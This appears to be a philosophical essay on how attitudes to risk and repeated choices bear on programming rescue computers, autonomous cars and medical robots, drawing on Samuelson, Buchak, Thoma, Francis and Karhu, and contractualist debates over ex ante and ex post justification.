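The loss becomes larger and more certain as more users choose caution. Suppose a hundred rescue centres can each set their attitude to risk, and half choose caution. The average number of people saved falls from 150, when every centre gambles, to 125, and there is a 0.8% chance that the cautious fifty save more people than they would have by gambling. If only ten centres choose caution, the average loss is five lives, and the chance that caution saves more people is 17%.

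The calculation also relies on Thoma's assumptions. If the true chance of success at Accident 2 were 30%, always going there would save only 90 people on average, and the safe policy would be better. If a single fault could ruin every attempt at once, repetition would not make the total predictable.

Where the assumptions hold, supporters of the low-level response have to say that letting cautious dispatchers decide is worth losing fifty more lives, on average, in every hundred rescues, and that a regulator who can foresee this loss should not step in.

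## Whether many repetitions justify ignoring risk

Someone who controls a hundred independent rescues can be nearly sure of saving more people by gambling every time. Decision theorists disagree about whether that makes gambling rational, and about whether it should influence a person who faces only one rescue. The near-certainty disappears if there are too few cases, or if a single mistake affects them all.

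### Samuelson's bet

Paul Samuelson once offered his lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss. A colleague could call the toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. Samuelson reports in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that one of them refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would take 100 such bets.

The rescue case has the same structure as the colleague's bet. Compared with saving one person for certain, sending the team to Accident 2 saves either two more people or one fewer, with equal chances. Over 100 bets, the colleague would win $5,000 on average. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance that the colleague would lose money at one in 2,300. The risky policy has the same chance of saving fewer people than the safe one over 100 rescues.

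Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake, and proved a theorem to show it. Let u be the utility of wealth, W the colleague's wealth and X the result of one bet. He refuses a bet when

E[u(W + X)] < u(W)

Suppose this holds at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Then whatever the first 99 bets bring, adding the hundredth lowers his expected utility. The same is true of the 99th bet and of each one before it. If Wₙ is his wealth after n bets, then

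E[u(W₁₀₀)] < E[u(W₉₉)] < … < E[u(W₁)] < u(W₀)

So a hundred bets are worse than none.

The condition about wealth is demanding because the colleague has to refuse the next bet whether the first 99 have left him $9,900 poorer, $19,800 richer, or anywhere in between. Thoma shows in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) that if the colleague's caution comes only from the shape of his utility function, these refusals imply that an extra dollar when he is $2,000 richer adds at most 0.2% of the utility that a dollar adds just below his present wealth. Large winnings would mean almost nothing to him, so he should refuse the long series too.

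Samuelson warned that his theorem may not apply to someone who would accept single bets at a higher income. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) shows that expected utility theory can allow a person to accept a long series of good bets while refusing each one alone.

One example is the dispatcher whose utility is the square root of the number of people saved. Once she has saved one person, the gamble brings the total to one or four, with an expected utility of 1.5, while the safe rescue brings it to two, with a utility of 1.41. She also prefers gambling twice to playing safe twice, although she refuses to gamble once.

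A dispatcher would refuse any number of gambles if each further life added half as much utility for her as the one before. Her utility function is exponential, so she is equally cautious whatever the total so far. Zhao considers such people extraordinarily risk averse, and gives the example of someone who would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10.

Repetition can even make a good bet less attractive. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, calculates that a person with one common type of utility function needs wealth of at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, and at least $1,103 to accept eleven. Someone who starts with $1,103 would have $3 left after eleven losses, and under this utility function being almost penniless is so bad that even a very small chance of it counts heavily.

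Someone who refuses one bet but accepts a hundred may depart from expected utility theory without being irrational. Stefánsson finds that the strongest argument for irrationality relies on a dominance principle. Under this principle, a person who would rather not add another bet whatever the first 99 bring must prefer 99 bets to 100. Stefánsson thinks that anyone who believes caution can be rational has good reason to reject the principle. Before the first toss, a cautious person may care about how widely the total result could vary, and gains on the other bets will probably cover a loss on the hundredth. Once she knows the first 99 results, she faces the hundredth bet as a single gamble.

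Samuelson also objected to choosing whichever option will more probably leave a person better off. Under that rule, a person should accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also make preferences circular, so that someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A low chance of saving fewer people therefore doesn't by itself justify the risky policy, because the size of the possible loss matters too. In the rescue case the likely losses are modest. If only 30 of the 100 attempts succeed, which would be very bad luck, the risky policy saves 90 people instead of 100.

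### How risk-weighted utility treats repeated rescues

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows someone to refuse one gamble and accept a hundred without giving later lives less value. It ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and gives the option the value

REU = u₁ + Σ (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) × r(pⱼ)

where j runs from 2 to n and pⱼ is the probability of doing at least as well as uⱼ. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r.

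If utility is the number of people saved, Buchak's sample agent, who uses r(p) = p², values one risky rescue at 0.75. With two risky rescues, she has a 75% chance of saving at least three people and a 25% chance of saving six. Together, the two rescues are worth 3 × 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or about 1.88, which is still less than the two people she could save for certain.

Squaring the probabilities values a gamble at the average result of the worse of two independent runs, because the chance that both runs reach a given total is the square of the chance that one does. When each run is a single rescue, the worse one usually saves nobody. With a hundred rescues per run, both runs will probably save close to 150 people, so the worse one saves about 141.5 on average.

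| Number of rescues | Safe policy | Risky policy, as Buchak's agent values it | Value per risky rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.09 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.4 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 100 | 141.5 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,473 | 1.47 |

As the number of rescues grows, the value per rescue approaches the risk-neutral figure of 1.5 lives, though more slowly for more cautious agents. Someone who uses r(p) = p⁴ values a single gamble at only 0.19 lives, but she too prefers the risky policy once there are ten rescues. If the chance of saving three people is 34%, she needs more than 5,000 rescues to prefer it, compared with about 1,600 for Buchak's agent.

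### Whether a lifetime of choices removes caution

Thoma uses this feature of the theory to argue against it. People make many risky choices over a lifetime, such as between a reliable way to get to work and a faster one that may make them late, or between a dull restaurant and an unpredictable one. Thoma argues that someone who follows Buchak's theory and thinks about all these choices together should treat each small one almost as a risk-neutral person would.

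The argument needs two assumptions. One is that a rational person tries to choose as she would if she considered every decision in her life at once. The other is resolute choice, which means picking the best plan at the outset and sticking to it.

The main alternative is sophisticated choice, in which people predict what they will do later and choose accordingly. Suppose Samuelson's colleague squares probabilities and is offered one bet a day for a hundred days. On the last day he will face a single bet and refuse it. Knowing this, he refuses on the 99th day as well, and so on back to the first. He ends up with nothing, although at the start he values taking all the bets at more than $4,000 and would pay nearly that much to bind himself to taking them.

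People can commit to future choices by programming a machine in advance. A cautious user who expects to face the same risk often might therefore want her artificial agent to gamble each time, even though she would refuse each gamble if the agent asked her at the time.

Defenders of Buchak's theory can reject either assumption. They could say, for example, that people may consider their choices one at a time or all together, as they like. Thoma replies that a very cautious person could then accept every gamble by considering them together, and a daring one could refuse them all by considering each separately. The function r would no longer capture a steady trait, such as prudence, as it was meant to. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, had already objected that the case for Buchak's theory comes from isolated choices, while the theory applies to a person's whole situation.

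Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that much of Thoma's argument is right. If any two options differ in expected value and are both followed by the same series of independent risky choices, Buchak's theory ranks them by expected value, provided that the series is long enough, its risks stay within limits, and the theory's risk function r is continuous. The later choices needn't resemble the first one.

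However, a long enough series of choices may take more than a lifetime. Wilkinson shows that for any fixed number of later choices, the theory differs from risk neutrality if the person is cautious enough or the stakes are high enough. A political leader deciding whether to start a war, for example, won't face many other decisions on that scale. Options with equal expected values are another exception, because a cautious person will keep preferring the safer one however often the choice recurs.

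People near the end of a series are an exception too, if they make each choice in light of what they will do later. Zhao, who defends resolute choice, accepts that someone with few decisions left may have no reason to ignore risk. Two dispatchers with the same attitude to risk could then have reason to respond differently to identical accidents, because one has just started the job and the other is about to retire.

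### What this means for the dispatcher

Thoma's 2019 conclusion concerns small stakes, and the stakes in a choice between the lives of four people are not small. But this difference is a defense of the low-level response only if the dispatcher's other work carries little risk by comparison.

Suppose the dispatcher squares probabilities and cares about how many people she saves over her whole career. The number she saves on her other calls is uncertain and independent of this rescue, and it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two lives. The gamble then adds about 1.21 lives to the value of her career, while the safe rescue adds one, so she should gamble even if she never faces this choice again. In the 34% version, the standard deviation would have to be nearly 30 lives before she had reason to gamble. An experienced dispatcher might well have a standard deviation of two lives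 on her other calls, and perhaps one of nearly 30.

This argument applies less strongly to low-level agents who never make other choices with lives at stake. A driver who swerves or brakes once in an emergency may be such an agent, though even that driver takes small risks with other people's lives on every trip.

A dispatcher can refuse to add up lives across other centres because their accidents are not hers to decide, but that reason doesn't apply to her own calls. If she still wants to save the one person for certain, she has to argue that she owes the people in danger today something that saving more lives over her career can't replace. This is a moral claim about single cases, and Buchak's mathematics alone doesn't support it.

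If artificial agents had a risk dial, users would have to choose the period it covers as well as the level of caution. With the dial set to r(p) = p², the computer would play safe if it applied the setting to each rescue separately, but gamble if it applied the setting to a year's rescues together. If the period is long and the computer handles many rescues, a moderately cautious setting makes almost no difference.

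### How many cases are enough

The same question arises for designers and regulators, whose case for gambling depends on how many choices they control. Three figures determine how many cases make the risky policy nearly certain to do better. They are its average advantage in each case, d, the standard deviation of that advantage, s, and the chance of doing worse that the designer will tolerate. For a large number of independent cases, the number needed is roughly

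n = (z × s / d)²

where z is about 2.58 if the designer will accept a 0.5% chance of doing worse, and about 1.64 if the designer will accept 5%.

| Choice | Average advantage in lives per case | Standard deviation | Cases needed for a 0.5% chance of doing worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue with a 50% chance of saving three | 0.5 | 1.5 | About 60 |
| Rescue with a 34% chance of saving three | 0.02 | 1.42 | About 33,500 |
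| Changing lanes instead of staying | 0.001 | 0.084 | About 46,000 |

The 34% version needs so many cases because the gamble is only slightly better on average than the safe choice. Cutting the average advantage to a twenty-fifth of its size multiplies the number of cases needed by more than 500. The number also depends on the threshold, and decision theory gives no basis for choosing 0.5%. A designer who accepts a 5% chance of doing worse needs about 13,700 rescues.

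A small firm and a national regulator may therefore reach different answers. Suppose each rescue centre faces the 34% version twice a year. A firm that supplies 50 centres would handle 1,000 such rescues in ten years, and the risky policy would still have about a one-in-three chance of saving fewer people. The firm would need 335 years to reach 33,500 rescues, while a regulator whose rule covers 5,000 centres would need less than three and a half years.

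If the firm and the regulator both square probabilities and look ten years ahead, the firm should choose the safe policy and the regulator the risky one. People in identical accidents would then get different treatment depending on the size of the company that supplied the software, unless the regulator imposed its own choice.

The firm's answer also depends on which rescues it counts. If it includes every other rescue its software directs, the total may already be uncertain by far more than 30 lives. Given the same attitude to risk, the firm should then gamble in the 34% version as well. So the high-level response needs a rule about which cases belong together, just as the low-level response does.

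Controlling more cases does not reduce the largest possible loss. Samuelson noted that an insurer who doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it could lose. Insurance makes each owner safer when more owners share the same ships. He thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2, which would have divided the original risk instead of adding to it. A regulator who takes charge of more rescues can only add risks. The risky policy becomes safer only because its average advantage grows faster than its spread.

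### When most attempts will fail

Some people would object to the risky policy even if they were certain of the total. Suppose a ferry with 200 people on board is sinking, and a rescue team has a 1% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody. The team could instead save one person elsewhere for certain. Going to the ferry has an expected value of two lives, so a risk-neutral computer would send the team there.

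Trying to save x people has a higher expected value than saving one for certain whenever the chance of success is greater than 1/x. For three people, the chance must be above a third, so 34% is barely enough. For 200 people, it must be above 0.5%.

Over 3,000 independent choices like the ferry one, always going to the ferry saves about 6,000 people on average. The safe policy saves 3,000, and the chance that the ferry policy saves fewer than that is less than one in 1,000. But about 2,970 of the ferry attempts fail, and in each failure someone dies whom the team could certainly have saved.

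A person who dislikes the ferry policy only because its results are uncertain should accept it when there are thousands of cases. Someone who thinks it is wrong to abandon a person for a 1% chance has no such reason to change her mind, because repetition does not alter what happens to the abandoned person in each case. She rejects using expected value to compare these options, and would do so even if the better total were guaranteed.

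The ferry policy also raises a practical doubt about whether the estimated chance of success is right. If the true chance is 0.4% instead of 1%, going to the ferry saves only 0.8 people on average, and the safe policy is better. A rescue service that has attended few sinking ferries could hardly tell these two chances apart.

### When one error affects every case

The calculations so far have assumed that the cases are independent. In Zhao's example of dependent cases, a single toss settles all 100 of Samuelson's bets, so the colleague has an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000. Anyone who refuses one bet would also refuse this package.

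Most real cases are somewhere between full independence and a single toss. Suppose each of n results has the variance σ², and any two have the correlation ρ, which is zero for independent results and one for results that always move together. The variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of 1,000 rescues is no more predictable than the average of ten independent ones. In the 50% version, the risky policy would have roughly a one-in-six chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy, no matter how many rescues it covered.

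Artificial agents that share software can easily share errors. Suppose every car in a fleet misjudges how fast traffic is approaching from behind. The designers believe that changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of causing a fatal collision, but the true figure is 0.2%. Over 100,000 lane choices, changing lanes then kills 400 people on average, while staying in lane kills 300. The size of the fleet makes this worse result nearly certain, just as it would have made the better result nearly certain if the estimate had been right.

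The possibility of such an error doesn't always favour caution. If the designers think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 0.2%, the expected number of deaths from changing lanes is 220, still well below the 300 expected from staying in lane. Staying in lane would have the better average only if the error were more than 50% likely. Designers who square probabilities would stay in lane if the chance of error were above about 29%. But even designers who still favoured changing lanes could no longer say that it was virtually certain to save lives. With a 10% chance of error, changing lanes has about a 10% chance of causing more deaths than staying in lane, and a larger fleet would not reduce that chance.

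Leaving the choice to owners would limit the damage from a shared error, but it would also save fewer lives when the designers' estimate was right. If half the cars stayed in lane, an average of 350 people would die instead of 400 when the estimate was wrong, and 250 instead of 200 when it was right. Variety among users makes the total less extreme, but it lowers the average number of deaths only if the designers are more likely to be wrong than right.

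Not knowing the rescue probability has a stronger effect. Suppose the chance of saving the three people at Accident 2 is the same in every case but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average chance is still 50%, so each risky rescue still has an expected value of 1.5 lives. But if the true chance is below a third, the risky policy does worse in the long run than the safe one. The probability that the true chance is that low is one in three, however many rescues there are.

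Buchak's sample agent would now choose the safe policy at any scale. She values a hundred risky rescues at 99.5 lives, compared with 141.5 when she knew that the chance was 50% each time. As the number of rescues grows, the value per rescue approaches one life but never reaches it. With this much shared uncertainty, even a moderately cautious regulator who controls every rescue in the country can have reason to play safe.

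Designers could reduce this extreme ignorance by keeping records. If they learned the true chance early and switched to whichever policy was better, they would save about 1.67 people per rescue on average, more than under either fixed policy. A single dispatcher would see too few cases to learn much, so the benefit depends on collecting evidence across many centres, though each centre could still make its own choice.

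However, people die while designers learn about rare dangers. Designers might have to observe about 10,000 lane changes to discover that changing lanes is twice as dangerous as they thought. They would expect ten fatal collisions and see about twenty. By then about 40 people would have died, ten more than if the cars had stayed in lane.

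## Whether a program may do what a person on the spot may not

The arguments for letting designers ignore risk have so far depended on how many choices they control. But unlike the people their machines replace, designers also decide in advance, often before anyone knows who will be in danger. This difference matters even if a machine makes only one choice.

Many proposals for low-level design overlook this. Thoma observes that many authors move fairly directly from a moral judgement about one dilemma to a view about how a machine should handle it. Surveys like the Moral Machine use the public's judgements in the same way. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, call the assumption behind this step the Reduction to Acts Thesis. The thesis is that people may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted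 to do the same in that situation.

The thesis's first claim is that a machine may be programmed to do whatever a human may do. The high-level response is incompatible with this, since under it a dispatcher may save one person for certain, but a regulator may not make every rescue computer do so. The second claim is that nobody may program a machine to do what a human may not do. Francis and Karhu mainly attack this second claim, though they think the first fails for similar reasons.

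Francis and Karhu argue that today's machines have no moral obligations. They are answering an argument for the thesis, which holds that a human and a machine in the same situation ought to do the same thing, and that people should program the machine to do it, because both would bring about the same effects. A toaster ought to toast bread only in the sense that it is defective if it doesn't. In that sense an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever it receives a properly authorised order, even at an innocent civilian, but its operator plainly ought not to aim it at one. Programmers give a machine a disposition, which may operate many times or never.

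In a seminar abstract for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Karhu lists three reasons why judging the program might differ from judging the act. Programmers may not know whom they will affect, an act may be different when it is repeated many times, and other people may change their behaviour once they know the program. Thoma's argument is about repetition, while the 2023 paper focuses on the other two.

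### When other people know the program

Suppose that fifty years from now a police department replaces its hostage negotiators with robots. It programs them to respond to any hostage-taking with immediate lethal force, which would kill both hostages and kidnappers, and announces this publicly. Would-be kidnappers know they will almost certainly die, so probably nobody takes hostages. Francis and Karhu think it may well be permissible to program the robots this way, although it seems wrong for a human operator to order such an attack during an actual kidnapping.

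The argument extends the philosopher Derek Parfit's observation that people can be better off being disposed to do something irrational if others can see that disposition. In the most extreme version, a country publicly builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone launches nuclear weapons at that country. Francis and Karhu say that programming the machine is almost certainly permissible, as long as rival governments are sure to respond rationally and nothing can set the machine off by accident.

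These conditions are hard to meet. Suppose that negotiators lose one hostage in twenty and the robots would kill every hostage. The lethal program would then have to deter more than 95% of kidnappings to reduce hostage deaths. A few kidnappers who haven't heard of the policy, or don't mind dying, could make the program worse than negotiation.

Where deterrence works, it is a reason to decide at a high level, because people can learn about one policy for every robot more easily than the settings on each one. But it makes no difference to the rescue case or Changing Lanes, since publishing the program doesn't make either accident less likely.

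### When nobody knows who will be harmed

Programmers may not know whether a situation will ever arise, and Talbot and colleagues argued in 2017 that this uncertainty can excuse a harmful program. They suggested that the constraint against harming someone might weaken faster than the probability of harm falls, while the reason to provide a benefit weakens in proportion to its probability. It might then be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death for the same chance of curing them.

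Francis and Karhu doubt that harms and benefits differ in this way. They also point out that the argument would not help a large manufacturer. If each car has a 0.01% chance of meeting the situation and the company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none meets it is only about 0.0045%. A large fleet makes the harmful program harder to defend, because the harm becomes almost certain.

Their own argument relies on ignorance about who will be harmed. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB. All have a disease that will develop into one of three equally likely stages, the same stage for all of them. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug reverses this, killing the patient who would have survived and curing the others. A medical robot can give it to all three patients or to none. The argument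 proceeds through four cases:

- In Case One, a human directs the robot and knows the stage. Giving the drug means knowingly killing one healthy patient to save two, which most people would refuse to do.
- In Case Two, the disease has developed but the human doesn't know the stage. Giving the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so it seems permissible.
- In Case Three, the disease has not yet developed, and someone must decide irreversibly whether to program the robot to give the drug later. The robot will act when the stage is known, but the programmer doesn't know it yet. The program also cuts each patient's risk from 2/3 to 1/3.
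- In Case Four, the human is again ignorant of the stage, but there is a separate drug for each patient, which affects only that patient.

If the program in Case Three is permissible and the act in Case One is not, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

An opponent can appeal to the Principle of Full Information, which Francis and Karhu take from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. Under this principle, if you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the missing facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now. In Case Two, the operator knows that she would refuse to give the drug if she learned the stage, whichever it was, so it seems she should refuse now.

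Francis and Karhu answer that this principle conflicts with other common judgements. Many people think preventing one death matters more than preventing any number of headaches. Delivering aspirin for minor pains adds traffic, which is bound to kill at least a few people. With full information, those who hold this view would therefore prefer to stop the deliveries. Yet few people believe the deliveries should stop.

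Case Four provides a more direct argument. Ali's drug halves his risk of death and affects nobody else, so the operator may give it. In the same way, a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient if the operation has a one-third risk of killing him and his cancer has a two-thirds risk. The same is true of Bianca's and Annabelle's drugs, whether or not the others have already had theirs. If the operator may give each drug, she may surely give all three, which has the same effect as giving the single drug in Case Two.

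The last step is the easiest to dispute. Together the drugs are certain to kill exactly one patient, although no single drug is certain to kill anyone. But a surgeon who performs enough dangerous operations is also virtually certain to kill somebody, and that is not a reason to stop operating on patients who each have a better chance with surgery.

Utilitarians don't need any of this, since they would give the drug in Case One as well. According to Francis and Karhu, an argument by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, given a few minor assumptions, only utilitarians can accept both a principle like Full Information and the rule that people should do whatever is in everyone's ex ante interest.

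### What the accident victims would choose

The same reasoning applies to the rescue case. Suppose someone will be one of the four victims and is equally likely to be any of them. Under the safe policy, she survives only if she is the person at Accident 1, so her chance is 25%. Under the risky policy, she survives if she is one of the three at Accident 2 and the attempt succeeds, so her chance is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. Before she knows where she will be, she should want the computer to follow the risky policy.

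The option with the better average result gives her the better chance in the other cases too:

| Case | Chance of survival under the cautious option | Chance of survival under the risk-neutral option |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue with a 50% chance of saving three | 25% | 37.5% |
| Rescue with a 34% chance of saving three | 25% | 25.5% |
| Ferry with a 1% chance of saving 200 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Changing Lanes | 99.90% | 99.93% |

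When everyone is equally likely to be in each position, a person's chance of surviving is the expected number of survivors divided by the number of people. Whatever saves more people on average therefore gives each of them a better chance of surviving.

Being cautious about her own survival can't change a potential victim's preference, because only two outcomes matter to her, living or dying. Caution means giving up some average value to avoid the worst outcomes, and she makes death less likely by choosing the policy with the higher chance of survival. Buchak's sample agent, who squares probabilities, values the two policies at 0.06 and 0.14 of a life. Any other weighting that rises with the probability would rank them the same way. The dispatcher's choice is different because she counts the people saved, and she could save none, one or three. It may be reasonable for her to give up a chance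 of saving three people to rule out saving none, but this leaves each potential victim with a lower chance of survival. Only a victim who also cares how many others die, perhaps because her family is in the same accident, could have a similar reason for caution.

This argument works for a single rescue and doesn't require rescues to be independent, unlike the argument from large numbers. Even if nobody knows the chance of success at Accident 2 and every value is equally likely, her chance of surviving under the risky policy is 37.5%.

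### When people's chances are unequal

The argument requires people to have roughly equal chances of being in each position. Suppose a farmer usually works alone, so that if he is one of the four victims, he has a 50% chance of being the one at Accident 1. The safe policy gives him a 50% chance of survival and the risky policy only 25%. In general, the risky policy is better for a person only if their chance of being the lone victim is less than a third. In the 34% version, the limit is about 25.4%, barely above the 25% from equal chances, so a very small inequality can reverse the result.

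Car occupants and pedestrians, for example, face unequal chances. Imagine a car that must either kill one pedestrian or swerve into a wall and kill its two occupants. A program that minimises deaths hits the pedestrian. Someone equally likely to be any of the three has a one-third chance of dying under this program, compared with two-thirds if the car swerves. But someone who never travels by car can only be the pedestrian, so her chance of dying in such a crash is 100% under this program and zero if the car swerves.

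A designer could reply that the pedestrian too would have chosen the program if she hadn't known whether she would be a driver or a pedestrian. But that ignorance is imaginary. Unlike the patients in Case Three, who each have a real chance of being saved by the robot, the pedestrian has no chance of benefiting from this car's program. The designer would have to appeal to the number of lives saved, or show that the pedestrian gains enough from the program in other situations.

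In Changing Lanes, unequal chances can favour the cautious driver. A program that changes lanes benefits a person only if their chance of being the one at the roadside is more than one in four. Someone who often travels by car on dual carriageways, but is almost never there on foot, would be safer if other people's cars stayed in their lane.

### Known and unknown victims

In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an action is right only if it can be justified to every individual, and many small complaints cannot together outweigh one large one. Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Ex ante contractualists discount each person's complaint by how unlikely the harm is before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post contractualists consider the complaints people will have once the harm has happened.

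Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. On the ex ante view, doctors should choose the second because it gives each child better prospects. On the ex post view, they should choose the first, because with the second some child will almost certainly die and have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Those who die would be statistical victims, meaning that people can predict roughly how many there will be but not who. If a third vaccine were certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the doctors knew, those children would be identified victims, and on the ex ante view the doctors should reject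 that vaccine.

This distinction lets a dispatcher defend choosing Accident 1 without appealing to caution about totals. Once the accidents have happened, the person at Accident 1 stands to lose a certain rescue, while each person at Accident 2 stands to lose a 50% chance of one. If the strongest single complaint decides, the team should go to Accident 1. The programmer, who doesn't know who will be where, can still justify the risky policy to everyone whose chances are roughly equal. The same reasoning doesn't support a driver who stays in lane. Staying exposes the person at the roadside to a 0.3% risk of death, while changing lanes exposes each person in the other car to a 0.1% risk, so the strongest complaint is against staying.

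However, the problem with the dispatcher's defence is that it would also justify sending the team to the one person even if Accident 2 offered a 99% chance of saving a thousand. Frick acknowledges a similar problem. He would rescue one trapped miner instead of spending the money to reduce 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. But with 1,000 other miners and 20 expected deaths, he accepts that his view "goes too far" and that other moral principles have to play a part.

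Rüger objects that ignorance of who will be harmed shouldn't matter this much. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them reinforced. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with a permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Rüger scores a healthy life at 10, life with the disfigurement at 9.5 and death at 0. Shooting the ordinary box then has an expected value of 9.62 for each hostage, and shooting the others 9.52. On the ex ante view, you would therefore let one person die to spare 25 people a minor harm, merely because nobody can see into the boxes.

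This is a strong objection to letting ex ante interests settle everything, but a weaker one to a risky rescue policy, because the losses on both sides are deaths. Rüger also finds it highly plausible that two people's claims should take priority over one claim of equal strength. Someone who agrees with him about the glass boxes could still program rescue computers to follow the risky policy if it were nearly certain to save more people.

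*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by what the decision-maker knows. This might separate Case Two of the Medical Robot from Case Three. In Case Two, the disease has already developed, so one particular patient is bound to die if the operator gives the drug. In Case Three, the disease may still develop in any of three ways. On this view, a designer may do in advance what an ignorant operator may not do later, provided that the future really is open. Rüger's 2025 survey of the debate in *Philosophy Compass* still presents the ex ante and ex post approaches as the two main opposing positions and discusses objections to both.

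### Whether the machine's act needs its own justification

Frick himself would not let a programmer use ex ante interests to justify everything a machine does later. His Decomposition Test applies to procedures with several stages, each carried out by a person or a machine standing in for one. People may adopt such a procedure only if the action at every stage is justifiable to each person at that time. The program in Case Three fails because the robot kills an identifiable healthy patient when it gives the drug to save two others. If only the strongest complaint counts, a program that sends the rescue team to Accident 2 also fails, since the person at Accident 1 could object at the moment of dispatch.

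To support the test, Frick describes the Automatic Experiment. A hundred children are paraplegic. A doctor can start an automatic process that picks ten of them by a fair lottery, performs lethal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the other 90. Frick thinks starting it is wrong, even if doing so is in every child's ex ante interest. Yet he would allow the doctor to give every child a pill that has a 90% chance of curing them and a 10% chance of killing them. The difference, he says, is that the machine's experiments cannot be justified to the ten chosen children.

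Francis and Karhu reply that when a machine kills somebody, people can ask whether it was right to program and deploy it. In their view, once people have judged all the human actions, nothing is left to justify, because the machine isn't a moral agent.

They also change the example to the Postmortem Experiment, in which the doctor presses a button that immediately kills ten children at random. Researchers then use the bodies to find a cure for the other 90, and none of the children object to their bodies being used this way after death. No stage imposes death on a child already picked out as the victim, so the procedure should pass the test. But if the Automatic Experiment is wrong, this seems wrong too. The test therefore isn't needed to explain why the Automatic Experiment is wrong. It may be wrong simply because it kills children in order to use their bodies.

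This reply removes Frick's main evidence but does not refute the test. The test sets a necessary condition for an acceptable procedure, and a procedure could meet it and still be wrong for another reason.

Other cases suggest that some limit is necessary. Francis and Karhu cite a variation on Frances Kamm's Ambulance Case, in which a community fits its ambulances with an AI braking system that will not stop for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more deaths among the patients on board. They also cite a version of John Harris's 1975 example, in which a program selects healthy people and kills them to save several others with their organs. Either program could be in everyone's ex ante interest, but most people would find the organ program abhorrent, and the ambulance program also seems wrong. Some philosophers, including Gogoll and Müller, seem willing to accept whatever is in everyone's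 ex ante interest. Francis and Karhu take no position on that and claim only that such interests provide some justification.

That leaves designers without a rule for when the justification is sufficient. But the rescue computer is a much easier case than the ambulance, because it doesn't kill anybody or use anyone's body, and it has to leave somebody without help whatever it does. Changing Lanes is closer to the ambulance because the car itself may kill people, but both of the car's options carry that risk.

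### Overriding the program later

It would be irrational to program the medical robot to give the drug and then stop it, since anyone who expects to stop the robot has no reason to program it that way. Yet this plan may seem right if it is right to program the robot to give the drug but wrong for a human to give it once the stage is known.

Francis and Karhu suggest restricting their claim to programs that nobody can override, like the one in Case Three. Alternatively, a justified program may give people a reason not to interfere later. They compare this to a lottery. Ten people could each receive ten units of resources, or eight could receive twelve and two receive five. The unequal division has a higher average, 10.6 units, so the group might choose it and draw lots. Once they know who has lost, they could still divide everything equally, but it seems they should respect the result.

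Many people change their choice about what is fair once they know how chance has turned out. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment on choices between equal opportunities and equal outcomes. Most commonly, participants chose equal opportunities beforehand, then switched to the option with the fair outcome once the uncertainty was resolved.

A dispatcher who can cancel the rescue computer's orders may do the same. Before the accidents, people who are equally likely to be any of the victims would want the computer to gamble. Afterwards, the dispatcher can see the one person the team would certainly save. If dispatchers cancelled half of the gambles, each potential victim's chance of survival would fall from 37.5% to about 31%. To get the full benefit, a designer has to prevent dispatchers from intervening or persuade them that the earlier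 decision still binds them.

### Judging a program as a disposition

Francis and Karhu consider replacing the Reduction to Acts Thesis with the Reduction to Dispositions Thesis. On this view, people may program a machine to do something in a situation if and only if an impartial human who faced the same pattern of situations would be permitted to acquire a disposition to do it. This would explain the hostage robot case, since a negotiator might be permitted to become disposed to respond with lethal force if having that disposition prevented every kidnapping.

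Francis and Karhu are not sure that the new thesis is true either. Acquiring an immoral disposition may be bad for a person in a way that has no equivalent for a machine. The world may also be worse for containing someone disposed to torture llamas, even if that person never meets a llama. If so, it could be permissible to give a machine a disposition that no human should acquire. But they note that it is unclear whether immoral dispositions really are bad in these ways.

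The new thesis also requires someone to specify the pattern of situations. For a rescue computer, the pattern could be the single rescue of this kind that a dispatcher might face in a career, or the thousands that the software will handle. If the potential victims have equal chances, the risky program is better for each of them under either pattern. If their chances are unequal and the designer has to rely on the total number of lives saved, the choice of pattern matters. Choosing one then means deciding whether the computer acts for the dispatcher or for the regulator.

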